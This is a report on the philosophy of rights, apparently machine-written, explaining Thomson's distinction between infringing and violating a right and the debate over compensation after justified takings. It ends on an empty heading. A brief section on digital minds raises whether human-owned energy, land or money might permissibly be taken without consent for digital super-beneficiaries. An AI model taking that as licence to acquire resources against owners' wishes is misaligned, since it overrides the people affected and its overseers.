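# Infringing and Violating a Right: Thomson's Distinction and the Duties a Justified Taking Leaves Behind

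## The question and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of rights, to infringe someone's right is to do something they have a right that you not do. To violate the right is to infringe it wrongly. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson drew this distinction in the 1970s to describe acts that go against somebody's right but are still permissible. The plainest examples involve property. Oddly, a person who rightly takes what belongs to someone else still seems to owe the owner something afterwards.

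A cyclist falls in a quiet street and cuts her thigh badly. Nora, who is walking past, has nothing that will stop the bleeding, but there is a bath towel on a washing line behind a low gate. She shouts, but nobody is home. She opens the gate, takes the towel and presses it on the wound until the ambulance comes, by which time the towel is ruined. Hardly anyone would say that Nora did wrong. But suppose she then goes home and never tells Peter, who owns the towel, what happened to it. That seems shabby at the very least. She should have left him a note, and probably the price of a towel.

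People usually have to pay for damage because they should not have caused it, like a careless driver, or because they agreed to pay, like someone who hires a van and brings it back scratched. Nora did nothing she should not have done and agreed to nothing, so where does her debt come from? Thomson answers that Peter had a right that people leave his towel alone, that he still had it while the cyclist was bleeding, and that Nora went against it. Other philosophers think that he had no such right at that moment, or that he had it but it is not why she owes him anything.

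An act like Nora's is a justified taking, which means taking or using someone else's property without consent when doing so is permissible all things considered. A residual duty is any duty to the owner that remains afterwards, whether to pay, repair, apologise or just own up.

### Claims and duties

The word "right" covers several things. Peter has a right to dry himself with his towel, a right to sell it, and a right that other people leave it alone. Only the last of these consists in a duty on other people. Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American law professor writing in 1913, called rights of that sort claims, and the name is still used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005), revised in June 2025, says that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can be to refrain from acting, as it is with Peter's towel.

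Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, put the same equivalence in symbols, which come out in plain type as

C(X, Y) p is equivalent to D(Y, X) p.

To say that X has a claim against Y that p is to say that Y is under a duty toward X, which Y discharges if and only if p is true. Suppose X is Peter, Y is Nora, and p is "Nora leaves Peter's towel alone." Peter's claim and Nora's duty are then the same moral fact, described from his side and from hers.

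The duty is directed, meaning that Nora owes it to Peter and not to his neighbours or the public. Peter can therefore release her from it, an ability that ownership normally includes. In the encyclopedia's example, the owner of a computer has no duty not to use it (a privilege, in Hohfeld's vocabulary), has a claim that everyone else not use it, and has the power to waive, abandon or transfer that claim. If Peter had once told Nora to help herself to his washing whenever she liked, he would have waived his claim against her, and her taking the towel would raise no puzzle.

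### Permissible, justified, excused

If a claim is the other side of a duty, then anyone who permissibly goes against a claim permissibly fails in a duty. There is no contradiction in this so long as "duty" and "ought" mean different things, and Thomson uses an example to show that they do. Someone promises a banana to each of two people, then can find only one banana. Her promises give her a duty to each of them, but it is no help to tell her that she ought to give a banana to the first and ought to give a banana to the second. Duties can conflict. As Thomson uses the word, what a person ought to do is what morality requires of her once the conflict has been resolved, and it cannot include two things that she is unable to do together. Not everyone uses "ought" this way. Thomson names Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus as philosophers who thought that both "oughts" could be true even with one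 banana.

An act is permissible all things considered when, given everything that bears on the choice, it is not the case that the agent ought, in this strong sense, to refrain from it. For Nora, that includes the cyclist's wound, Peter's claim, his being out, and her having no scarf of her own to use. Perhaps Nora was also required to take the towel, but the puzzle arises even if she was only permitted to.

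A justified act is not wrong, whereas an excused act is wrong but the agent is not to blame for it. If Peter had spent the morning goading Nora until she lost her temper and tore up his towel, she would have acted wrongly, but he could hardly complain.

Somebody might say that Nora in the original story is also merely excused, because she wronged Peter under pressure that makes blame inappropriate. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Thomson considered this reply as it applies to people who break open an absent owner's locked box for a drug that will save a child's life. She made two points against it. One is a test, offered "without great confidence", that an act is a wrongful but excusable infringement only if the agent ought not to do it. It would be false to tell Nora "You ought not to take that", so by this test her act is not a wrongful but excusable infringement.

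Her other point is about blame. Everyone agrees that nobody should blame the rescuers. If their act was not wrong, that explains why. Anyone who thinks it was wrong needs another explanation, and the usual excuses do not fit. Thomson lists rage provoked by the owner, not being fully aware of what one is doing, and worry so frantic that nothing else seems to matter. But rescuers can be calm and can weigh everything up before they touch the box. Thomson wrote "a child" rather than "our child" so that a parent's panic could not serve as the excuse. Nora has never met the cyclist, and she too can be calm.

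This does more to shift the burden of explanation onto the other side than to prove anything, and Thomson then simply assumed that the reply was false. She didn't need to refute it in that article, because her opponent thought the acts she was defending were neither justified nor excusable, so she would have disagreed with him either way. The reply matters more for Nora's debt, because if Nora did wrong, she owes Peter what any wrongdoer owes, and there is no puzzle to solve.

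### Infringing and violating

Thomson introduced the terms "infringe" and "violate" in *Self-Defense and Rights*, the Lindley Lecture she gave at the University of Kansas on 5 April 1976, which the university's philosophy department published as a pamphlet the following year (Thomson 1977). The lecture was about killing. If a man is driving a tank at you, you may blow up the tank, and yet he has a right to life. One way to reconcile these claims is to suppose that his right had exceptions from the start. Thomson thought that people suppose this because they believe it is never permissible to go against a right, and she wanted terms for stating and denying that belief. If someone has a right that p, anyone who makes p false infringes the right, and anyone who acts "wrongly, unjustly" in making p false also violates it. To believe that rights are absolute, in her sense, is to believe that every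 infringement of a right is a violation of it.

Thomson used the distinction in the 1977 article, published in the *Arizona Law Review*, to argue about redistributive taxation. In April 1977 the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a lecture on euthanasia at Michigan and Stanford. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) adopted the distinction, credited it to Thomson by name, and added the example that became its standard illustration, a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard.

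*The Realm of Rights*, thirteen years later, restated the definitions for claims. Y infringes X's claim when Y lets the state of affairs that X has a claim to fail to obtain, and Y violates it when Y also ought not to have let it fail. Changing "makes false" to "lets fail" widens the idea slightly. A friend who promised to water Peter's plants and then stayed in bed has infringed his claim, though she can hardly be said to have brought anything about. Thomson also reserved the verb "to wrong" for violations, while admitting that this is stricter than ordinary usage. By these definitions, Nora infringed Peter's claim but did not violate it or wrong him.

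The difference is that the cyclist's need overrides Peter's claim. Overriding a claim means outweighing it, so that infringing it is permissible even though the claim still exists. That last point is contentious, and not all writers who use the word "override" mean to include it. According to Feinberg, William Frankena thought that people have a standing presumption of a right to life, and that something else can override this presumption in a rare conflict, leaving no actual right to infringe. Thomson uses the word to mean that the actual right is outweighed but still exists.

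A claim's stringency is how much it takes to override that claim, and an absolute right would be infinitely stringent. A philosopher who wants rights to be absolute can still hold that Nora may take the towel, by treating Peter's right as a specified right, one whose full content or conditions already include its exceptions. On that account, Peter only ever had a right that people leave his towel alone when nobody is bleeding in the road.

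In ordinary English "infringe" and "violate" are interchangeable, and Thomson herself mixed them before she defined them. Early in the 1977 article, she imagines a villain who will kill five people unless you kill one. In a sentence counting the rights at stake on each side, she begins with rights "infringed" and ends with "violations". Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book she was answering, treats rights as constraints on action that people must not "violate". In Thomson's narrow sense, violating a right means infringing it wrongly, so Nozick's constraint would forbid only what is already wrong. She therefore took him to mean "infringe", which makes his claim the very strong one that no one may go against a right at all.

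In the 1977 lecture, Feinberg says "claim-right" for what Thomson calls a claim. When he uses "claim" alone, he sometimes means only that a person has reasons of some weight for getting something, and these reasons may not amount to a right. In this report, "claim" always has Thomson's sense.

Philosophers still argue over whether the distinction is worth having. Oberdiek (2004) discusses its place in the theory of rights in *Lost in Moral Space*, and in May 2025 the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy published an article by Jesse Spafford on rights infringement and compensation.

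### Digital minds

The same vocabulary can describe takings much larger than that of a towel. Here, a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. Digital minds might fit that description, since they could be quick to copy and cheap to run. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might then do much more good if it went to them. But human beings own the energy, the land and the money (human holdings, for short), so the question is whether anyone could permissibly take some of it without the owners' consent, as Nora took the towel, and what the taker would owe them.

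That application assumes that some digital minds have interests with moral weight, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and add that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness. The example of Nora and Peter does not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

Their case depends on two propositions, both of which Thomson and Feinberg accept. Some of their critics reject the first, so they have to explain Nora's debt, if she has one, another way. Others accept the first but reject the second, which in its general form is the compensation thesis.

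1. When Nora took the towel, she infringed a right of Peter's.
2. Because she infringed his right, Nora has a special duty to Peter to make good at least part of what the taking cost him.

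## The view that a justified taking still infringes a right

Thomson and Feinberg start from the claim, which most people will grant, that someone in Nora's position owes the owner something. They ask how she could owe him anything unless she had infringed one of his rights. Since she did nothing wrong, they conclude that a person can infringe a right without acting wrongly.

### The drug in the locked box

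Thomson sets out the argument in her *Arizona Law Review* article, using a case she labels (A). A child will die unless somebody gives him a certain drug soon. The only supply that anyone can get hold of in time is yours. You keep it in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town, so nobody can ask you for it before it is too late. The rescuers break open the box, take the drug and give it to the child. (In a companion case, (B), they reach you by telephone and you refuse.)

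You own the box and the drug, so you have a right that nobody break into the box without your consent, and a right that nobody remove the drug and give it to someone else without your consent. Thomson thinks that the rescuers infringe both rights but violate neither. She tries to rule out two other views on which the rescuers are not to blame.

One view is that the rescuers did wrong but have an excuse. Thomson replies that rescuers who are calm and know exactly what they are doing have no excuse, and that nobody could truthfully tell them they ought not to go ahead.

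The other view is that you had no such rights at the time. On this view, you had at most a right that people leave your box and your drug alone when no child needs the drug to stay alive. A child did need it, so the rescuers did nothing you had a right against.

Thomson thinks that these seemingly opposite verdicts both come from the belief that rights are absolute. If infringing a right is always wrong, then either the rescuers infringed your rights and did wrong, or they did no wrong and you had no right for them to infringe. Someone who holds that belief has to choose one of these, even though both fit the case badly.

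Thomson argues that you did have the rights, because when you get home the rescuers will have to pay you at least some of the cost of mending the box and replacing the drug. You might tell them to forget it because, in the circumstances, you don't mind bearing the cost, but they must at least offer. Thomson asks why they would have to offer if you had no right that they leave your things alone.

You can let the rescuers off, which suggests that they owe the money to you in particular, just as they had owed it to you to stay away from the box. But Thomson's question is rhetorical, and it supports her view only if it has no other good answer.

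### Writing the exceptions in

A year earlier, in the Lindley Lecture, Thomson had used steak instead of a drug. You are rich and keep plenty of steak in a locked freezer on your back porch. A child with a protein deficiency will die without some. The rescuer calls to ask whether you will lend or sell her a steak, but your answering service says you are away for the weekend and they don't know where.

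In that lecture, Thomson separated two ways of trimming your right so that it does not cover the rescuer's act. Under moral specification, you have a right only that people not break into your freezer wrongly or unjustly. Under factual specification, you have a right only that they not break into it unless they have a child on their hands who will otherwise die of protein deficiency. Either way, the rescuer did nothing that you had a right against, and Thomson again asks why the rescuer would then owe you anything. At this stage, she thought that the rescuer's owing compensation shows "conclusively" that you had a right which the rescuer infringed.

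Apart from the problem of payment, she also doubted that a trimmed right could explain why an act is permissible or not, which is what people appeal to rights to explain. Her main example was self-defence, in which a man may blow up the tank that somebody is driving at him. A believer in moral specification will say he may do so because the driver has a right only not to be killed wrongly, and the man would not be killing him wrongly. But this answer assumes that the killing isn't wrong, when we wanted to know why it isn't.

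Factual specification looks better at first, because "he is trying to kill someone" is at least a fact about the driver, but its list of exceptions keeps growing. It will need an entry for a driver who is hallucinating and believes he is defending his family, and another for the workman on a side track in a case Thomson takes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, where the driver of a runaway trolley can save five people only by steering towards him. Nobody has finished the list. As far as Thomson can see, the only way to write it is to work out case by case when killing is permissible and then adjust the right to match, and a right built that way cannot also explain why the killing is permissible.

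Defenders of specified rights have answers to this objection. Shafer-Landau, for example, suggests in *Specifying Absolute Rights* that the exceptions might be few and general. Thomson's own approach has the same difficulty, as she admitted later in the lecture. If "his right is overridden" just means "it is permissible to infringe his right", it explains nothing either. Anyone who talks about overriding needs a way to tell how stringent a right is without already knowing when people may infringe it, and Thomson does not give one in the lecture. The objection therefore does not favour her view over its rival, so she must rely on the debt instead.

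### The cabin in the blizzard

Feinberg came to the distinction while defending voluntary euthanasia against people who say that the right to life is inalienable. This led him to ask whether anything about that right is absolute. He called a right absolute if its owner has it in all possible circumstances, which is not what Thomson meant by the word. The right to life, as people ordinarily understand it, doesn't seem absolute in this sense, because many who believe in it also accept killing in war, in self-defence and as a punishment. Yet Feinberg found it hard to give up the feeling that something in the right never changes, and he described three ways philosophers have tried to say what it is.

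Frankena's method of presumptiveness holds that only the presumption of a right never changes, so anyone who interferes with a person's life, liberty or property always needs a justification. On this view, Peter's ownership of the towel would give Nora a reason to look for something else, but once the cyclist's need outweighed that reason, Peter would no longer have a right for her to infringe.

Feinberg took the name "full factual specification" from Thomson, who attacked the method. Under this method, what stays constant is a long, complicated right that includes all its exceptions. Feinberg guessed that a full statement of the right to life would fill at least a book, and he thought the right would no longer be obvious. Almost everybody agrees that there is a right to life, but they would disagree about a complete statement of it, which would have to settle abortion and capital punishment.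 People could still agree on a few narrow statements, such as that it is always wrong to shoot a normal adult in the back of the head to get money for luxuries. Beyond those, anyone who accepts this method has to say that our rights are absolute but that we don't know exactly what they are.

Feinberg called the remaining method justified infringement. A person keeps an actual right throughout, but other people may sometimes infringe it. Feinberg tentatively described this as "justified injustice", qualified by "as it were". A right could then be absolute in his sense, because its owner never loses it, but not in Thomson's, because infringing it is not always wrong. He thought this method was compatible with the others and that different cases might need different ones.

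Feinberg uses the case of a cabin to show that justified infringement does happen. You are backpacking in high mountain country when an unexpected blizzard puts your life in danger. You stumble on a cabin that is locked and boarded up for the winter and is obviously somebody's private property. You smash a window, climb in and shelter there for three days until the storm dies down, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks that you are surely justified in doing this and that you have still infringed the owner's clear rights.

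Feinberg knew that a critic could describe the case in either of the other ways, by saying that the owner had only a presumptive right or that his right had an exception for emergencies. He did not claim to have refuted this, but he replied that anyone who says it has to reject the way most people actually understand property rights. He based this on what most people think should happen afterwards. We would not think it inappropriate, he wrote, for you to express gratitude to the owner and regret for the damage. "More importantly", almost everyone would agree that you owe him compensation for the food, the window and the furniture. Feinberg described only the compensation as something you owe. He did not mention an apology, which would normally suggest that you had done something wrong.

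According to Feinberg, you owe compensation for the same reason that people have to repay a debt or return what they have borrowed. Borrowing is innocent, so repayment is neither a punishment nor an act of generosity. If you had infringed no right of the owner's, Feinberg says, he might still be a suitable object of your sympathy, patronage or charity, but those are not the same as compensation. If lightning burnt down a stranger's cabin, you might send him some money. He could hardly object if you gave it to somebody poorer instead, but the man whose chairs you burnt could, even if he were rich.

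But unlike a lender, the cabin's owner never agreed to let you use his property. The obvious reason borrowers have to give things back is that they said they would, and you made the owner no such promise. In both cases, though, one person uses something while it still belongs to another. A critic who thinks the owner's right lapsed for those three days will say that Feinberg needed to show that the cabin still belonged to the owner while you used it.

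### The child on the tank

Feinberg thought that some justified killings infringe the victim's right to life without violating it, but that these are rare. Nobody supposes that a man who kills an attacker in self-defence must compensate the attacker's heirs, and for cases like that Feinberg was willing to use presumptive or specified rights. His example of a killing that does infringe a right is the "innocent shield", which he took from Thomson's lecture, though the term is Nozick's. A malevolent man has tied a child to the front of a tank and is driving it at you. You have nowhere to hide, but you have an anti-tank gun. You fire it and kill them both.

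Feinberg says that self-defence presumably justifies you and that you owe the driver nothing. But you have infringed the child's right to life, and you would have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with her parents. "Somehow" is apt, since it is hard to think what would count as compensation. It is also odd that the duty is to her parents when the right was the child's. In the towel and cabin cases, the person whose right is in question is still there to receive the money.

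In the lecture, Thomson was more guarded about this case, saying only that you can presumably go ahead and fire. Her remarks about compensation concerned an innocent threat, someone who endangers your life through no fault of their own. She thought that if you kill such a person to save yourself, you do owe compensation, "for I take your life to save mine", and so you have infringed a right.

Thomson did not think that a trolley driver who steers towards one workman to save five has to compensate the workman's heirs, but she left open the possibility that he infringes a right. She took a debt of compensation as a sign that someone has infringed a right, but she did not conclude from the lack of such a debt that no right was infringed.

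### The widget maker

*The Realm of Rights* gives a fuller version of the argument, which starts from promises. In its example, you manufacture widgets and sign a contract to deliver a hundred to one company next Friday, then another to deliver a hundred to a second company on the same day. This morning you learn that your supplier has let you down and that, through no fault of your own, you can make only a hundred widgets by Friday.

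Thomson thinks that fairness requires you to warn both companies and to try to buy a release from one of them. Neither has to give you a release for nothing. If there is no time to bargain, you might properly deliver to the first company, because its contract came first and it would lose more without the widgets. But you would then have to absorb at least part of the second company's loss.

If claims were absolute, at most one company could have had a claim to its widgets, because it cannot be true that you ought to deliver to both. A defender of absolute claims could say that a promise produces a claim only if it turns out that you ought to keep it. Or he could say that every promise produces a claim, but only a claim that you deliver the widgets if and only if you ought to. Thomson thinks both proposals get the order of explanation backwards, since what you ought to do depends partly on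 what claims people have. They also fail to explain your dealings with the second company. If it had no claim that you were about to infringe, it had nothing to release you from and you had nothing to pay it for. She concludes that the "simplest account" of why you need to ask beforehand and pay afterwards is that both companies had claims to their widgets.

She then applies this to property. A man's child falls seriously ill, and by far the shortest way to the hospital is across a corner of someone's land. He may certainly cross it. If the corner is a meadow and he does no damage, he need not worry, though he would do well to tell the owner later. If he has to drive through plantings central to the owner's livelihood, he ought to ask first if there is time, and if there isn't, to pay for at least some of the damage. His need makes it permissible to cross, but Thomson does not see why it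 should also make the owner bear the full cost.

In 1976 Thomson took a duty to pay to show "conclusively" that there was a right. By 1990 she argued that the right was part of the simplest account of the facts, which now included a duty to ask. This more modest argument is better because it requires only that other explanations be worse, not that they be impossible, and because those explanations must now account for the duty to ask as well as the debt.

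Thomson considers a rival view that accounts for both facts. On this view, the second company had a claim only that you deliver the widgets, obtain a release, or pay for the loss. You paid, so you satisfied the claim and infringed nothing. She objects that this gives payment too much weight. If you are able to deliver and simply don't feel like it, sending a cheque is not good enough. Likewise, if Peter's only right were that people not take his towel without paying for it, anyone with enough money would be free to take it.

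Williams and Marcus had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same evidence, that both "oughts" can be true. They pointed to the "moral residue" that choices like the widget maker's leave behind, meaning the guilt and the need to make amends. Thomson thought they had assumed that a promise can matter afterwards only if the promiser ought to have kept it. In her view, the promisee's claim can explain why it still matters. She also thought guilt makes sense only if you were at fault for failing to keep the promise, or could have tried to negotiate a release and didn't, or can pay and won't. Otherwise, regret makes sense. By that standard, Nora might reasonably regret taking the towel, but she would have nothing to feel guilty about unless she went home without leaving a note.

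Courts have sometimes reached the same combination of verdicts. Thomson discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case from 1910, simplifying some of the details. A shipowner had agreed to unload and leave a dock by ten o'clock. Just before ten a storm came up, and there was a real risk of losing the ship if it put to sea. The dock's owner had gone, so nobody could ask him. The ship stayed, and the waves slammed it repeatedly against the dock. The court found that the shipowner had acted "prudently and advisedly" but had to pay for the damage. Thomson thinks it simplest to say that he had a legal duty to cast off and that this is why he had to pay. The passages she quotes from the judgment compare him to a starving man who takes what he needs to live and must pay for it once he is able, but they don't say that he had a duty to cast off. The case is good evidence that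 people can owe money for reasonable acts, but it doesn't settle why they owe it.

### When nothing is owed

Thomson did not believe that every infringement leaves a duty to compensate the victim, and she lists the exceptions in her discussion of broken promises. The loss may be far bigger than anyone could have expected, as when a student stakes his house and car on his teacher's being in her office at four o'clock. It may be a loss that nobody can make good, such as a death. The victim may be able to bear the loss much more easily than the person who broke the promise, or may prefer to bear it out of friendship. Insurance may cover it, or the two may have reason to share it. There may be no loss, or one too small to bother with. Fault also matters, and in some cases the fact that the person who broke the promise was not at fault may suggest that the victim should bear the loss.

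Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, takes this passage to exempt people who infringe a claim blamelessly. That is stronger than what Thomson wrote, which was that a lack of fault "may" have this effect in some cases and certainly not in all. If it always did, her own examples would be wrong, because the widget maker is entirely without fault and still has to pay, as do the people who break open the box.

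The duty that remains after these exceptions is fairly weak. Someone who has broken a promise may not disregard the other person's loss, and must take reasonable steps to see that he doesn't suffer for having relied on her. Whether she has to pay him depends on many things besides the broken promise. Thomson doesn't list exceptions for property separately, but she treats the two kinds of claim alike, and most of the exceptions readily apply to property too. For example, Nora would have little to pay for if Peter had been about to throw the towel away.

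### The argument in steps

Thomson and Feinberg differ over details, but the argument they share goes roughly like this.

1. Someone who takes another person's property to save a life, in circumstances like those of the towel, the box and the cabin, acts permissibly.
2. Afterwards the taker owes the owner payment for at least part of the loss.
3. The best explanation of this duty is that the taker infringed a right of the owner's.
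4. So the owner still had the right during the emergency, and the taker infringed it.
5. To violate a right is to infringe it wrongly, and the taker did not act wrongly.
6. So the taker infringed the owner's right without violating it, and not every right is absolute in Thomson's sense.

Step 5 needs only the definition and step 1. Step 2 is less secure than Feinberg's "almost everyone" suggests. Foot imagined having to miss an appointment to help the victim of an accident. She wrote that she would say she was sorry, meaning that she regretted it, but that she would certainly not have to make restitution if it wasn't her fault. Thomson found this "remarkably cavalier", and wondered whether Foot was thinking only of cases where the other person is slightly inconvenienced. That seems likely, since it is harder to believe that Foot would have thought she owed nothing after burning a stranger's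 furniture.

Step 3 is the weakest. Neither Thomson nor Feinberg gives much argument for it in the 1970s. Thomson asks why else the rescuers would have to pay, and Feinberg says that without an infringed right there could hardly be a duty to compensate. Spafford points out that treating the debt as evidence of an infringed claim presupposes the compensation thesis, that infringing a claim is the sort of thing that creates a special duty to pay. Thomson's exceptions weaken the thesis without refuting it. If infringements sometimes leave no debt, something besides the infringement must help determine when there is one, and a critic may wonder whether that other factor could explain the debt by itself.

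Shafer-Landau holds that moral considerations that fall short of rights can account for what the hiker still has to do. Thomson herself offers another explanation at the end of the 1977 article, where she says you should be paid because the burden of saving the child should not fall on you alone. That may be right, but it sounds like a point about sharing costs fairly, and it might hold even if your rights over the box had lapsed.

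Thomson gives a partial answer in the later book, where she treats the duty to pay as part of what a claim is. Peter's claim to his towel consists of several constraints on other people's behaviour. Normally they ought to leave it alone. If they can't, they ought to ask him first when that is possible, and otherwise they may have to pay him afterwards. This makes the inference from the debt to the claim much more direct, but the claim then explains less, since it partly consists of the duty it was supposed to explain. The argument then depends on whether these constraints belong together.

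The duty to ask is the best reason to think that a justified taking still infringes a right. Nora shouted before she opened the gate. Fairness about costs might explain why she should leave Peter the price of a towel, but it doesn't explain why she should have tried to get his permission. If he had no right in the matter, he had no permission to give. A defender of specified rights could reply that Peter's right has an exception only for emergencies in which nobody can reach him. That would explain why Nora should have shouted, but the defender would still need another reason why she should leave the money.

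## The view that a justified taking infringes no right

Some philosophers think the hiker outside Feinberg's cabin has no duty to the owner to stay out while her life depends on getting in. Thomson holds that she has this duty but may break in because her need outweighs it. The other philosophers don't see what makes it a duty if she may disregard it on the very night it applies to her. Since the owner has a claim that she stay out only if she has a duty to the owner to do so, they conclude that the owner has no such claim.

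Shafer-Landau sets out the puzzle in four statements:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without the owner's permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without that permission.
4. But it is permissible for the hiker to use it without permission.

These statements cannot all be true. Shafer-Landau takes the fourth for granted, and thinks that the second follows from the first and the third from the second. He therefore gives up the first, and says that the owner has a narrower right than we thought. In 1995 he complained that nobody on Thomson's side had said which step they reject. But Thomson had done so in 1990, when she separated duties from what a person ought to do, which blocks the step from the second statement to the third. Shafer-Landau replies that "duty", in its full sense, means that the contrary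 act is forbidden.

The dispute is partly verbal, but there is also a substantive case against the owner's right. Danny Frederick, in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, a blog post defending Thomson's side, argues that it cannot be permissible both for the hiker to enter and for the owner to keep her out. If the owner is at home and tells her to go away, he acts wrongly, and she may force the door. So during the storm she need not stay out and he may not exclude her, although excluding people is the main purpose of an exclusive right. Frederick still thinks that the right exists, because she will owe the owner amends. Anyone who thinks that the right has gone therefore has to explain in some other way why she owes amends.

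### Exceptions and conditions

Spafford separates two ways of saying that the owner has no claim against the hiker's using the cabin to survive. Shafer-Landau writes exceptions into the content of the right, so the owner's claim is that the hiker not use the cabin unless her survival depends on it. He has that claim before, during and after the blizzard, and she never goes against it. In the other version, which Spafford credits to Christopher Wellman, the claim is simply that the hiker stay out, but the owner has it only if her survival doesn't depend on going in. He loses the claim when the storm traps her and presumably regains it once she can safely walk down.

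Both versions permit the hiker to enter the cabin. They differ on a question Thomson's supporters often raise, which is how an owner who bought his cabin lawfully and has done nothing wrong could lose a right because a stranger got caught in the snow. Shafer-Landau answers that the owner loses no right. On his view, people keep their rights until they waive them or forfeit them by misconduct, but this implies that we are more often mistaken about what those rights are. Suppose there are identical cabins on opposite sides of the mountain, and the hiker reaches only one. For Shafer-Landau, both owners have the same right with the same exception, and the one who loses his chairs is a moral equal who had worse luck. On the conditional version, that owner also loses a claim for three days.

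Thomson objects that specified rights explain nothing. Shafer-Landau replies that Thomson must weigh the same considerations to know when someone may infringe an unqualified right. Each side can reach any verdict the other reaches, so neither can win by producing better verdicts.

He also claims that specified rights have an advantage, because we can deduce whether an act is permissible from the specified right and the facts of the case, whereas an unqualified right never settles the matter, since something might outweigh it. That is true, but we can deduce the verdict from the specified right only because someone already included it in the specification.

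### Oberdiek and Botterell

Oberdiek's 2004 article set out to rebut Thomson's arguments for including the distinction between infringing and violating a right in the theory of rights. In later work he argued for specified rights, using property as his main example. People who think of rights in general terms have to ask what a right protects, and then whether someone may act against it anyway. Oberdiek treats these as a single question, because he thinks we find out what a right covers by asking what it is justifiable to do in the circumstances.

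One of his arguments is that rights rest on more fundamental reasons. Suppose people have property rights because they need some security and the ability to make plans. Those are good reasons for giving the owner control of his cabin, but they hardly justify letting a hiker freeze on the step. If a right extends only as far as the reasons for it justify, the owner has no right to keep the freezing hiker out, and the hiker infringes no right by going in.

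Oberdiek accepts the awkward consequence that, if the owner's right doesn't cover this case, no right of his gives the hiker a duty to compensate him. She might have some other reason to pay, but on this view people are mistaken if they think she owes the money because she went against his property right. Oberdiek offers an explanation for why people find this mistake attractive.

Botterell (2008), in *In Defence of Infringement*, argued that Oberdiek's criticisms of Thomson fail and that the category of infringements is secure. Oberdiek stood by his criticisms in a reply.

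Someone who sides with Thomson can grant that rights rest on reasons but deny that the reasons disappear in a blizzard. The owner still needs a window to keep the snow out, and he was still counting on finding food in the cupboard. These things matter even though the hiker's need is more important. To conclude that the owner's right doesn't cover this case, Oberdiek needs the further premise that a right exists only where the reasons behind it prevail, which is very close to what he is trying to prove. But his opponents must also explain why outweighed reasons still amount to a right. Frankena would have said that they amount only to a presumption. The hiker's debt to the owner is again supposed to show that they amount to more.

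### A right to be paid

Shafer-Landau thinks the hiker very likely does owe compensation, and he offers several ways to explain this without an infringed right. In one, a driver who fills her tank at a petrol station must pay the owner, though she has infringed none of his rights. He has a right that people not take his petrol without paying, which is itself a specified right and is enough to explain her debt.

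Patricia Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, replies for Thomson's side that this is a fallacy. Their theory is that infringing a right leads to a duty to pay, and it doesn't follow that everyone who has to pay has infringed a right. But Thomson and Feinberg infer the owner's right from the hiker's debt, and if there are plenty of debts without infringements, that inference needs more support. A better reply is that the driver agreed to pay when she used the pump, whereas the hiker's debt needs explaining because she agreed to nothing.

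Shafer-Landau also suggests that the debt comes from a general rule. If people could take one another's things without permission or payment, the results would be terrible, and that might justify a rule requiring payment, even for someone who isn't a utilitarian. Such a rule could also apply in emergencies. A hiker who knows she will have to pay for the furniture will look for firewood before she burns the chairs. The money would naturally go to the owner, who might otherwise put steel shutters on his cabin. Shafer-Landau doesn't endorse this theory, and says only that Thomson and Feinberg have to rule it out. The theory explains why there should be a practice of paying, but it is less convincing about a hiker whom nobody saw and whose honesty will influence no one, since most people would think she owed the money anyway.

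A third explanation, which Frederick attributes to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, makes compensation part of the owner's right. Normally the owner has a right that the hiker not raid his cabin. In the blizzard this becomes what Gaus calls a "liability-right", a right that she not raid it without compensating him. She therefore infringes no right if she compensates him, but violates his liability-right if she leaves without paying.

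Thomson had rejected a similar right for promises, because it would let anyone with enough money buy her way out of a promise. That objection does not work here, because on a sunny day the owner has his ordinary right, and no sum of money entitles a stranger to break his window.

Frederick objects that the proposal leaves out "the moral dynamic of wronging a person and then making amends". He thinks the hiker owes the owner something because she has wronged him, even though she was permitted to. Thomson would say only that she infringed his claim. In the comments under the post, Mark Friedman asked what wrong there could be if the hiker contacts the owner afterwards and offers him $1,000, and he thinks he has gained from the exchange. Frederick answered that until she pays, the owner will feel that she has wronged him.

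Friedman could have said that he might lend a friend money without feeling wronged every day until the friend returns it. Gaus proposes that the hiker owes the owner money without having wronged him, so Frederick needs more than the feeling that she wronged him.

His account handles the case of an absent owner better. He thinks the hiker owes the owner not only money but also some acknowledgement that she used the place without the owner's consent, and that without it she treats the owner merely as a means. If she leaves an envelope of banknotes on the table with no note, she has fully respected the owner's right to payment, but it still seems she ought to have told him what happened.

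Friedman suggested putting the acknowledgement into the right as well. Frederick replied that such additions could go on for ever. By his account, Wellman replaces the cabin owner's ordinary right with a "compensation right" and, if the hiker is too poor to pay, a "latent compensation right" that she pay if she ever can. Frederick compares this to how astronomers once preserved the theory that the planets circle the earth by adding circles to their circles. Thomson's view needs only the owner's original right, and it explains payment after a justified taking in the same way as payment after a burglary.

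In *The Defeasibility of Rights*, Cody Gomez (2024) responds to a related worry by modeling rights as defaults, general rules that hold unless something defeats them. We assume a bird can fly until we learn it's a penguin, and we don't need a separate rule for every bird. Likewise, Gomez thinks we can use a right to reach a verdict in a new case without adding exceptions to it or creating a new right for each occasion.

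Friedman did not think the extra rights were ad hoc, because they all apply the same idea, that nobody's rights extend to what other people may permissibly do. Frederick then relied on Thomson's objection that rights defined in this way can't explain what is permissible, and Friedman was "at least half-convinced".

The penniless hiker is a more serious problem for Gaus's proposal than the number of rights. If the owner has a right that she not use the cabin without paying, and she knows she will never be able to pay, then she would violate his right by going in. Nobody thinks she should freeze because she is poor. With Wellman's latent right, she may enter now and must pay later if she can, which avoids this problem. But then the owner's right doesn't restrict entry. She only acquires a debt by going in, which is an idea lawyers already have.

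### The ship and the dock

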